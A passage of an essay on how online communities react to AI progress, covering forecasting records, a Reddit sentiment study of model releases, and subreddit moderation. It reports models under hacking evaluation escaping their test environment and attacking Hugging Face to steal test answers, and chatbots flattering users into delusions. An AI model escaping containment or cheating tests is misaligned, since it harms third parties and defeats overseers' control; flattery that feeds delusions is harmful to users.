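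Members have been less accurate about society than about the technology. They expect mass automation, shorter working lives and abundance in the years after AGI. According to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI had not had large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026, which is what most forecasters had predicted. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were hiring again.

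Members of r/singularity correct each other. On December 31, 2025, a member denied a rumor that in the previous two weeks AI had solved several Erdős problems, open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The next day, a member gathered predictions for 2026 and asked which would "age like milk".

### Where cautious forecasters were too slow

Cautious forecasters have been less accurate about what AI systems can do. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected what those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have been quite accurate.

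The table gives some of the forecasts he checked. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The evaluation group METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that AI completes 80% of the time.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
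| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of his panel on the first two measures, so the typical forecast was further off than his. He did better on the time horizon, predicting six hours by the end of 2026. Revenue is the only measure he may have overestimated, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

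He traces many of his errors to arithmetic. When a score improves by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a system gain two points and expects two more will soon be far behind, since 2% becomes 4%, 8%, 16% and then 32%. Members of r/singularity learn from Kurzweil to expect exponential growth, the basis of his case for an early date. On benchmarks, that expectation has been more accurate than the superforecasters' cautious forecasts.

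The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median estimate was about 2054. There are seven of these problems, with a million dollars offered for each. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years. Todd himself had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

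Researchers had not always been so slow to anticipate AI progress. In the first of Grace's surveys, in 2016, they predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared these predictions with events up to ChatGPT and concluded that, taken together, they were "just right". Predictions that were too late and too early canceled out. The median researcher expected AI to write a passable high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022. The median researcher also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by 2021, which was too early.

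The later predictions on that list have been less accurate. A member of r/singularity posted the list in April 2024 and asked how it matched reality. It predicted that AI would do routine, publishable research in mathematics by 2059. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, though the 2016 question also required the machine to think of the theorems itself. Commenters under *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled that researchers surveyed as late as 2023 didn't expect AI to write simple Python programs until 2025, although it probably already could at the time of the survey.

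None of this makes an early AGI date correct, because Todd scored forecasts about tests, money and a few measurable uses, while AGI is a claim about most or all intellectual work. *AI 2027*, a scenario describing an especially fast route to AGI, was one of the more accurate forecasts he reviewed, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. It underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Given that record, the early dates on r/singularity look much more reasonable than they did in 2022.

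### Whether the date has already passed

By late 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman were saying that the singularity may already have happened, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of its early stages, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics.

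Marcus objects that none of the executives has defined "singularity", and argues that none of the available definitions has been met. If it means technology growing beyond human control, people can still switch the systems off. Kurzweil's version, in which humans merge with AI through brain implants, plainly hasn't happened. Good's version requires a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and current systems don't. Marcus's point about definitions doesn't depend on his record on mathematics.

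Predictions on r/singularity about when AGI will arrive depend partly on how members define it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defines it as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. A member who counts an agent that finishes a day's programming as AGI may say it is already here, while one who is waiting for a robot plumber will give a date in the 2030s. At the start of 2026, members were sharing a 2023 prediction by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that AGI would transform society and people would still be asking whether it was really reasoning.

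## How model releases and alarming news change the mood

Discussion of a new model on AI forums usually follows a pattern. Executives first hint at the model or demonstrate it on stage. Users then try it, compare it with the demonstration, and post their delight or disappointment. Complaints tend to fade if the company fixes the model or releases a better one.

Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" worked as a teaser, describing humanity as close to building digital superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that some readers on social media tried to guess which unannounced discovery lay behind it, while others accused Altman of hype. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-5, and r/ChatGPT filled with complaints.

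Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, measured reactions like this one across 35 releases by six companies.

### How the study measures a reaction

The researchers started with 849,603 posts made to 20 subreddits between October 2022 and December 2025. They dropped posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed, which left 668,063. The subreddits cover particular products or companies, such as r/ClaudeAI, r/grok and r/DeepSeek. r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI supplied 68% of the posts. The researchers did not include r/singularity, r/Futurology or r/ControlProblem.

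To find which model each post was about, the researchers first had a language model read every post and match the AI products named in it to a catalogue of 189 entries, so that "GPT4" and "ChatGPT4" counted as the same product. They instructed it not to guess. About 363,000 posts named at least one product. To check the results, one of the researchers labelled 397 posts by hand, and the language model matched 83% of the names exactly.

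Next, the software classified the author's attitude to the model as positive, neutral or negative. It did this only for posts that named a single model, since an author comparing two might praise one and condemn the other. An attitude counted as positive or negative only if the author stated it openly. Questions, jokes and excitement about trying something new all counted as neutral.

Three people labelled 150 posts to test this step. The software found 40 of the 42 posts that most of the labellers called negative, but it also called 11 others negative. It labelled 34 posts positive, where the people found 26. The totals for both positive and negative posts are therefore probably somewhat too high. The error matters less for comparisons over time, because it should affect earlier and later posts about equally.

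The last step compared equal periods before and after each release. The researchers generally set the length by the shortest gap between a company's releases, so that one launch would not run into the next. The window was 25 days for DeepSeek, 46 for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic, 104 for Google and 131 for Elon Musk's xAI. For each attitude, the change is

$$\Delta = \frac{b}{B} - \frac{a}{A}$$

Here $A$ is the number of posts before the release, and $a$ is the number of those that show the attitude. $B$ and $b$ are the same counts for posts after the release.

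For GPT-5, there were 7,588 posts before its release and 9,106 after, and the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points. If 35% of the earlier posts were negative, the number of negative posts rose by 55%, from 2,656 to 4,125, or 45.3% of the later posts. Part of that rise came from more people posting. At the old share, 3,187 of the later posts would have been negative. The other 938, about 20 a day, reflect the change in mood. That last number doesn't depend on the assumed 35%, because it is 10.3% of 9,106.

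### Which releases pleased and angered users

Over the whole period, 38% of the posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. People whose software works have little reason to post about it, so the posts are probably more negative than the average user's opinion.

The trend differed by company. The negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, mostly because the neutral share shrank. For Anthropic, which makes Claude, the positive share rose from about 20% to 35% between late 2023 and late 2025, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%.

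The table shows the releases that Rahimzadeh and colleagues discuss most, plus Claude 4.5. Changes are in percentage points.

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
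| Claude 4.1 | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 2,695 | 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| Grok 3 | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |

After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of posts about an "expectation gap", a mismatch between what users expected and what they got, rose by 19.4 points. Software had sorted the posts into 236 themes, and no other theme moved as much after any release the researchers examined. OpenAI had demonstrated a model that talked in real time, let people interrupt it and saw through a phone's camera, but most of this was missing or limited at launch. One user asked the model every day whether it could use the camera yet, and it kept saying no. Overall sentiment barely moved, because people were excited by the demonstration and annoyed at the wait.

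GPT-5 drew the worst reaction of any OpenAI release since ChatGPT. It replaced models that people had built into their work and habits, including GPT-4o. Some users wrote as if they had lost a friend, and a campaign to bring GPT-4o back soon followed. Others reported that their writing and coding routines had stopped working. The fastest-growing themes were a perceived decline in quality and disappointment after hype.

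The mood partly recovered after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. Users complained less about what GPT-5 had taken away, but few were enthusiastic. The share of negative posts fell 4.3 points, after rising 10.3 points when GPT-5 came out. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the net rise, because the 46-day period after GPT-5's release ended before the 46-day period preceding GPT-5.1 began, and the share could have changed in between.

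The two changes can be added together for Claude because Anthropic released Claude 4.5 exactly 55 days after Claude 4.1, so the same 2,695 posts serve as the "after" for one and the "before" for the other. The share of negative posts rose by 6.4 points and then fell by 7.7, ending slightly below where it started. Two events, rather than Claude 4.1's design, explain much of the dip in mood. Anthropic brought in weekly usage limits, which it had announced before the release, and in late August it acknowledged a bug that made the model perform worse.

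Claude 4 had the most favorable reception in the study. Its release coincided with the general launch of Claude Code, a programming agent previously available only as a limited preview. A sample of 100 posts from the themes that shrank contained 13 mentions of Claude Code, while a sample of 100 from the themes that grew contained 64. Users were praising a tool that did a particular job for them, though complaints about price and limits also rose.

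In January 2025, DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company, drew more users than its servers could handle, and many newcomers ran into error messages and outages. Posts about DeepSeek's models rose 19-fold. Some users called its engineers geniuses, while others objected that R1 refused or deleted answers on politically sensitive subjects. R1 ranks as the worst-received release, but that ranking is uncertain. The share of negative posts rose 16 points, give or take roughly nine, because there were only 119 earlier posts for comparison.

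### How far to trust the cycle

The full cycle of disappointment and recovery is less regular than its reputation suggests. Of the 35 releases, 18 produced no statistically detectable change in sentiment. Some of these had very few posts, but others, such as Grok 4 and Claude 3.7, had thousands. OpenAI's releases after ChatGPT had no reliable average effect on sentiment. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the releases people remember, fit the pattern well.

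The comparison also can't separate the effect of a release from the effects of other events in the same weeks. Google's 104-day window after Gemini 2.5 included an unpopular replacement of the model, the company's annual conference and a change to free access. Shorter windows would reduce that problem but leave fewer posts to compare.

The theme figures are less reliable than the sentiment figures. To save computing time, the researchers divided the posts into 365 batches and checked each post only against the themes found in its own batch, so a theme the software missed in a batch counts as absent there. After GPT-5.1, complaints about "perceived limitations and censorship" fell by 10.6 points, to almost nothing, while "moderation restriction frustration", which is nearly the same complaint, rose by 3.5 points. Some of this change probably comes from the software labeling similar complaints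 differently. The same problem could have raised or lowered the 19.4-point figure for GPT-4o.

Like most studies of Reddit, this one covers only text, so it misses reactions posted as pictures or videos. The people it studied are also unusually keen users of these products.

The study's main limitation for understanding AI risk is that its software recorded what people thought of a product. If someone wrote that a model was frighteningly good at breaking into computers, the software could count that as a favorable opinion. Fear of AI and satisfaction with it can rise together, so the study can't show whether worry about danger follows the same cycle.

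### The Hugging Face break-in

The data end in December 2025, so two large events in 2026 can only be judged from individual threads. Those threads have dates and votes, but there is no comparable count from before the events.

The first was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced within days that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

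Hacker News users seem to have paid much more attention to the story once OpenAI admitted responsibility. A thread about Hugging Face's own announcement had nine comments when mfiguiere (2026) posted OpenAI's admission, and the new thread reached 1,099 points by the next day. Points and comments are different measures, and there may have been other threads on the first announcement, but the difference is large.

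The tone was mixed from the start. Fifteen minutes after the link went up, three comments arrived within 40 seconds of each other. One user wrote, "We are living in crazy times." Another said the model had only wanted to do well on its test and added, "Good bot." A third suspected that OpenAI's staff were exaggerating and asked why a model with internet access would bother with a complicated attack to get the answers. Others replied by quoting OpenAI's report.

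Much of the thread then turned to practical security. One user was isolating their home computers from the internet. Another replied that no AI a person could run would stop a leading company's unrestricted model, and a third said a small home server was easy enough to protect. Users also argued about whether a model could copy itself to other machines. One called this science fiction because the files are too big, and another said a few terabytes aren't hard to move.

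Readers of Tildes, a smaller general discussion site, were divided over the news in a 61-comment thread titled *Unreleased OpenAI model escapes containment and hacks into Hugging Face*. The top comment called it "fearmongering marketing" and got 51 votes. A reply got 55. It quoted Hacker News's leading comment, which asked why any company should build such systems if it couldn't contain them. A call for regulation got 38. Readers could vote for all three, and those who distrust OpenAI may agree with the first two, thinking the company both boastful and careless.

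Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found similar dismissals on the social network Bluesky. Users there repeated the marketing theory, and also argued that a program without intentions is nothing to fear and that the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answered that a company whose servers are under attack won't care where the attacker got the idea.

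The theory that OpenAI invented the incident as marketing is weak. Hugging Face reported the attack first, without knowing who was behind it, and Altman said OpenAI had paused training afterward. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argued that a company wouldn't invent an incident that held up its own work, though it promised to concede if the pause turned out to have another cause. It is more reasonable to think that both companies could gain from how they described the attack. OpenAI could present a security failure as evidence of its models' power, and Hugging Face, which promotes open models, could stress that it had used one to investigate.

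### Altman's remark about the singularity

On July 25, four days after the admission, Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The previous summer's essay had drawn both speculation and charges of hype, and the new remark drew more charges of hype. Most of the eight reader comments under Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* mocked Altman or the company. One called it a "marketing singularity". Another thought AI hacking looked "pretty cool", if it was real.

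Academic critics also refused to treat the break-in as a sign of awakening. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, pointed out that the break-in hadn't changed the models, because a model's parameters don't change while it runs. They blamed OpenAI's security and thought that talk of an agent "going rogue" excused the company. Marcus compared the episode to a drill, since people at OpenAI had started the test with the usual safeguards off. This is a good argument that the singularity hasn't arrived, but it is less reassuring about the next test, because the people running this one didn't expect the models to get out.

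Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) that the break-in caused panic among people who fear advanced AI. The dated threads contain more jokes, suspicion and technical argument than panic.

They also contain few people who say they have changed their minds. One exception is *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (mountainofmeat, 2026), posted on a privacy forum within half an hour of the news reaching Hacker News. The user admitted underestimating the damage a misaligned model could do, but nobody replied.

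People who already feared AI had less need to revise their views. Astral Codex Ten called the event the most predictable thing in the world and said it was hard to understand anyone who was surprised. The blog's mood improved that week because more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The study's positive, neutral and negative labels can't capture this reaction, in which bad news about a model raised hopes of a slowdown.

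### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, responded with alarm. In a post reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he said that people had named this problem for decades as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argued that the same methods should work on anything a computer can test, including improving AI. He added that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035.

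Others were unimpressed. A reader of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* asked why the AI wasn't working on plastic in the oceans. The reader objected to the choice of problem and didn't mention danger.

Some people also kept doubting the proof after it had been verified. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's maintainers declared full confidence in it the day after its release. By then, a self-described physics graduate student had claimed to have found a flaw, and accounts with large followings spread the claim. Singal writes in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the claim appealed to people who were already convinced that AI companies exaggerate. The student published a longer version on November 23, two days after the maintainers had endorsed the proof.

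Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes how Meta's AI chief responded to the prime number proof by warning that superintelligence was arriving, and how members of Congress then cited that warning when they called for a pause.

### Whether fear fades like disappointment

Forum users can check a complaint about a product more easily than they can check alarming news. A novelist can find out in an afternoon whether GPT-5 writes worse fiction than GPT-4o, and the complaint loses its force if the next version writes better. But a forum user can't repeat the Hugging Face attack or read 17 million lines of Lean. Most therefore have to decide whom to believe, and they had largely decided before the news came. A later release can't settle the question either, because worried people fear better models.

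This would explain why the replies in July and November sounded so familiar. Hacker News users have noticed the repetition. One found a 2026 thread about another mathematical result from OpenAI depressing because commenters repeated arguments from 2023 and ignored the mathematicians' remarks published with the result.

The alternative is that alarm does rise and fall, but that a handful of threads is too little to show it. A proper test would apply the before-and-after method to r/singularity, r/Futurology and r/ControlProblem, with software that looks for fear of AI instead of satisfaction with it. Even then, the events would be hard to separate. OpenAI's admission, Altman's remark and the employees' letter all came within about ten days in July. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that went viral on the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution,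 according to *Is This the Singularity?*

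## Subreddit splits and rules about doomers and accelerationists

How a forum reacts to alarming news depends partly on who its moderators allow to post. Reddit's sitewide rules forbid harassment, incitement to violence and vote manipulation, and require users to follow the rules of each community they post in. Volunteer moderators decide what else to prohibit, and they may exclude opinions as freely as spam.

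Many subreddits don't go that far. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traces subreddits' rules from 2011 to 2023. The largest group, with 634 subreddits, adopted a rule against harassment early and rarely departed from it.

### Three forums with different rules

r/singularity fits the common pattern. In April 2024 its moderators asked members to stay on topic, be respectful and avoid advertising, and encouraged discussion posts. The forum's description takes it for granted that superintelligence is coming soon, but no rule required members to agree or to welcome it. That month one member asked whether "luddites" would stop being angry at image generators if the companies paid artists royalties. Under the rules, an angry artist was free to answer.

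r/accelerate opened as a pro-AI alternative to more skeptical forums such as r/singularity and r/Futurology, according to Latin Times (2025). Its moderators exclude opponents of fast development. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a listing by a company that sells keyword alerts for Reddit, describes two forums of this kind but omits their names. The larger, with 30,911 members, is probably r/accelerate. Its description opens with "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" and calls its members AI maximalists. The other had 125 members and turned away neutrals as well.

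Such a rule limits what people can say about AI risk. A member of r/accelerate could in principle write that AI might kill everyone, but people who believe this usually want to slow AI down, and arguing for that on the subreddit risks a ban.

r/ControlProblem starts from the opposite belief, that AI smarter than people could cause human extinction unless someone works out how to control it. In late 2024, when it had about 21,800 subscribers, its moderators told newcomers to read at least one introductory text before posting. They singled out posts that claimed to have solved the problem or dismissed it as a non-issue, and said neither was welcome.

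That is a request to read, and moderators can't check whether anyone has done it. In 2023 they tried something closer to an entry test, hiding posts and comments until the writer had completed a short online approval process. The rules displayed in late 2024 did not mention this process.

The moderators seem to have applied the reading rule loosely. One member argued that AGI would probably be aligned by default. Microsoft's Copilot understands "Don't be an ass!" without explaining that it is not a donkey, the member wrote, so an AGI told to make paperclips should understand that nobody wants the whole universe turned into them. The post came close to calling the problem a non-issue, but it ended with "What am I missing here?" and was still listed among the forum's recent submissions later. Presumably the moderators tolerated it more easily because it invited an answer.

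| Forum | What moderators turn away | What a critic can still do there |
|---|---|---|
| r/singularity | Off-topic posts, advertising, disrespect | Argue against AI, and risk downvotes |
| r/accelerate | People who oppose AI or want it slowed | Read, and reply somewhere else |
| r/ControlProblem | Claims that the problem is solved or isn't real; off-topic posts | Ask whether the problem is real, after some reading |

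### How r/singularity lost its optimists

r/singularity's growth came first. The forum gained about 42,000 members in 2021 and 1.6 million in 2023, by The Hive Index's figures. The newcomers' worries drove some long-time members to r/accelerate, where the moderators promised to keep such complaints out.

The tone of r/singularity was still changing in early 2025. In a discussion among people concerned about AI safety, one said that the subreddit had become much more worried about safety in six months. Another complained that one activist's memes about AI risk were making r/singularity, r/ChatGPT, r/Futurology and several other forums all alike. Defenders pointed to the memes' respectable vote totals. The critic replied that people who disliked the memes might have stopped visiting, leaving only those who liked them to vote.

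Departures like these can change a forum even when its moderators are neutral. Suppose 500 optimists and 500 skeptics vote on every post, each strictly by whether they agree. Every post then gets a net score of zero. If 200 optimists leave for a friendlier forum, skeptical posts get a net score of +200 and optimistic posts get −200. Under the ranking formula that Reddit used to publish, an optimistic post would then have to be more than 57 hours newer than a skeptical one to rank above it. Few readers would see the optimistic posts, which would give more optimists a reason to leave.

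Real voters aren't so strict, and Reddit may have changed the formula. But the example shows why a forum that tolerates every view can end up displaying only one. The people most willing to answer r/singularity's pessimists leave, and they lose most of their audience when they do. If Notifier's larger forum is r/accelerate, it had fewer than one member for every 120 on r/singularity.

*Science, AskScience, and BadScience* (Hessel et al., 2016) studied older splits between closely related subreddits and found that users who tried the spinoff generally became more active in the original forum. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review, reports that the spinoff overtakes the older forum in participation in about 25% of cases, and suggests that lighter moderation, a broader subject or a better name may explain why.

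r/accelerate has a narrower subject and stricter moderation than its parent, so on that account it is unlikely to overtake r/singularity. The finding about loyalty may not carry over either. Someone who enjoys r/science has every reason to visit r/AskScience too, whereas people who joined r/accelerate to get away from r/singularity have less reason to go back.

### Arguments for and against excluding opponents

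The main argument for viewpoint rules is that they save time by settling basic questions that members of large forums would otherwise debate repeatedly. People who want to discuss how to control a superintelligence can't get far if every thread returns to whether superintelligence is possible. Hobbyists who are excited about a new model may not want to defend their excitement to someone who thinks the company that made it should be shut down. Critics also have plenty of other places to post.

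The argument for restricting who can participate is stronger for r/ControlProblem than for r/accelerate. r/ControlProblem's reading requirement keeps out people who don't know the standard arguments but still admits those who have read them and disagree, whereas r/accelerate's ban on "decels" excludes people for their conclusion, however well they know the subject.

Critics argue that such rules keep members from encountering counterarguments. Researchers call the result an echo chamber, a group whose members reinforce one another's beliefs and rarely hear from outsiders. The evidence that Reddit produces echo chambers is mixed. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022), which reviews earlier work, notes that Reddit users tend to frequent ideologically similar subreddits, but that echo chambers are more prominent on Facebook and Twitter. It cites a study in which only about 1.2% of conspiracy-minded users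 interacted with the fact-checks aimed at them.

*No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (2021) found no evidence of an echo chamber among supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016. The study used comments and replies on Reddit's largest politics forum to reconstruct who was talking to whom.

That result applies more to r/singularity than to r/accelerate. Both camps could post on the politics forum, and its members evidently replied to each other, whereas r/accelerate's moderators remove one camp before any exchange can begin.

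But excluding opponents doesn't keep their arguments out. *Echo Chambers Exist! (But They're Full of Opposing Views)* (Bright, Marchal and colleagues, 2020) argues that people in an ideological echo chamber do engage with opposing views, mostly to undermine them, and that this helps hold the group together. On an AI forum, this would mean that members know the other side's claims quite well, but from screenshots and quotations chosen by people who think those claims are foolish. The people quoted can't reply to point out what was left out.

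No study has measured whether members of r/accelerate or r/ControlProblem have become more extreme since joining. Both forums also attract people who were already convinced, so even a large difference in opinion between r/accelerate and r/singularity would be weak evidence about the effect of the rules.

### The r/accelerate bans

In spring 2025, r/accelerate's moderators announced that they had also been quietly banning "a bunch of schizoposters" who believed that they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quoted the announcement. The moderators had already banned over 100 such users and had seen more of them that month.

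The moderator who wrote the announcement blamed the chatbots as well as the users, calling language models "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery). The moderator added, "There is a lot more crazy people than people realise." The complaint about AI was unusually blunt for a forum that existed to promote it. Users elsewhere on Reddit had begun describing the same fault in chatbots some weeks earlier.

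Latin Times reported that some of the banned users said they had unlocked spiritual truths or developed a "recursive AI". Members called them "Neural Howlround" posters, after a term in a self-published, unreviewed paper about feedback loops in AI. EnterpriseAM's *The dark side of AI flattery* linked the bans to a post on r/ChatGPT whose author said her husband believed the chatbot was giving him "the answers to the universe".

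The forum's rules were written to keep out people with a low opinion of AI, but the bans removed users who thought even more highly of it than other members did. In practice, the moderators were also distinguishing between people who expected a superintelligence soon and people who believed one had already arrived in a private chat. Most members would see an obvious difference, since others can check whether a forecast about 2029 came true but can't check a private revelation. Someone outside the forum might find the two beliefs more similar than the moderators did.

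The figure of 100 comes from the moderators, who judged strangers' mental health from their posts and could have mistaken a role-player or an ordinary crank for someone who was ill. Still, their description agrees with later evidence. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 102 of 185 reports of harm involved delusions. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious, and religious ideas and scientific discoveries were also common.

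Banning users who announce that their chatbot has "awakened" takes them off one forum, but it doesn't change their minds and may remove the last place where anyone argues with them. Adele Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* and found that these users typically posted long manifestos written by their chatbots, at first across many forums. Moderators of ordinary subreddits soon shut the posts down, which often prompted the users to start their own subreddits, Discord servers and websites. There they pasted in messages from their chatbots, so that two chatbots in effect held a conversation.

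Lopez thought psychosis was the exception among these users and that many cases were fairly harmless. Lopez's account cannot show that r/accelerate's banned users in particular followed this path, but it does show that a forum's rules created other forums without anyone intending it. One small subreddit in Notifier's listing, with 108 members, was for people "witnessing and tracking Symbolic Emergence". LessWrong's moderators were meanwhile turning away similar writers, an estimated 10 to 20 new ones a day, according to Raemon's Shortform.

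Reddit's own bans of whole communities have had similar effects. After Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, its users created at least 99 replacements, according to *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018). Reddit banned most of those too, and the rest got little traffic, probably because few former members knew about them. Subreddits about awakened chatbots break no obvious sitewide rule, so Reddit had less reason to ban them.

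Communities that prepare for a ban do better. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) recounts that after Reddit restricted r/The_Donald, a forum of Trump supporters, in 2019, its moderators built a backup site and pinned links to it at the top of the page. According to *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), participation fell after that community and r/Incels moved to their own sites, but some of the content may have become more extreme, so excluding people may not calm them down. However, these were hostile political communities under pressure from Reddit itself, and people who leave one AI forum for another have lost much less.

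### Rules on AI-written posts

Moderators also have to decide how to handle AI-generated text and pictures. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, found that subreddits' rules on AI content often concern images, and that moderators justify them by quality and authenticity. Rules on creative forums vary widely, according to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026). Some forums ban AI art, while others require a label or set limits such as one AI-generated post per user per week. On r/aiArt, by contrast, moderators protect AI art and forbid members to question whether someone made a picture with AI.

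r/ControlProblem's late-2024 rules barred "random ML model outputs". The word "random" leaves some latitude. Around that time a filmmaker asked for help with a realistic story about an AI takeover, and posted a list of early warning signs "refined by Claude".

r/opensource, a forum about software whose code anyone may use and change, took a much harder line on October 24, 2026. Its moderators barred any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI", according to Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (2026). Projects also had to be at least a year old and have roughly three or more contributors. Anyone who asked for an exception after trying to post would get a permanent ban, a rule the moderators tied to an estimate of 20 such messages a day. They told people who don't speak English to find another community, because they couldn't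 tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones.

The rules excluded some people who did not use AI. One user had maintained a package for nine years without it, but no longer qualified because nobody else had contributed to the package. Another moderator, who had learned of the changes from automatic notifications, publicly disagreed with the language rule. More than a dozen commenters asked whether the ban covered Linux, whose developers accept AI-assisted code if contributors disclose it. The moderator who announced the policy said that Linux met the minimum requirements, and that there was "no 'objective' way" to apply the rule on AI.

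Within days, r/opensource had a rival, r/TrueOpenSource, whose name follows an old Reddit convention also seen in r/TrueAtheism. Tom's Hardware's *Reddit’s r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers* reports that the r/opensource moderators acknowledged it as a possible alternative for people affected by their rules. Unlike in the r/accelerate split, the established forum adopted the strict rule and people who objected to it started the new one. The review's account of why spinoffs succeed suggests that r/TrueOpenSource has a better chance than r/accelerate of overtaking its parent.

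Subreddit rules about doomers and accelerationists may soon be much easier to enforce. Reddit's older moderation software, Automod, mostly searches for particular words, so it is nearly useless for detecting opinions. Someone can argue for slowing AI without using any of those words, and an accelerationist may write "pause" only to mock the idea. In August 2026 Reddit introduced Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a rule that moderators have written. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reported that Reddit had tested it with moderators from more than 700 communities and was offering it first to newly created subreddits. Reddit said the system wasn't ready to replace existing tools in large or complicated subreddits.

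The next breakaway AI forum could therefore screen out doomers or accelerationists from its first day. The screening would make mistakes, as software did when Rahimzadeh and colleagues used it to sort posts by attitude. Sarcasm and mixed feelings are hard for any reader to judge. Moderators can set Rules Hub to send them suspicious posts for review or to remove the posts automatically. Those with the most messages to answer have the strongest reason to choose automatic removal.

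## Why many engineers on Hacker News doubt AI extinction warnings

Skeptics on Hacker News, many of them programmers, tend to argue that extinction warnings are advertising or that AI tools are too unreliable to threaten anyone. Other skeptics say that nobody has explained how the catastrophe would happen, or that AI's present harms matter more. They meet people who fear AI in the same threads because Hacker News has a single front page and one team of moderators, whereas Reddit users who dislike one AI forum can start another.

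### Owner, rules and flags

Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, which owns and funds Hacker News, from 2014 to 2019, before working full-time at OpenAI. Readers have long suspected the site of favoring its owner's companies. According to Hacker News' *FAQ*, the site's staff are editorially independent and moderate less when a story concerns Y Combinator or a startup it funded. Y Combinator does get some privileges, such as front-page space for job ads and startup launches. Outsiders can't check the staff's independence directly, but July's thread about OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face was prominent, which shows that bad news about Altman's current company can get attention there.

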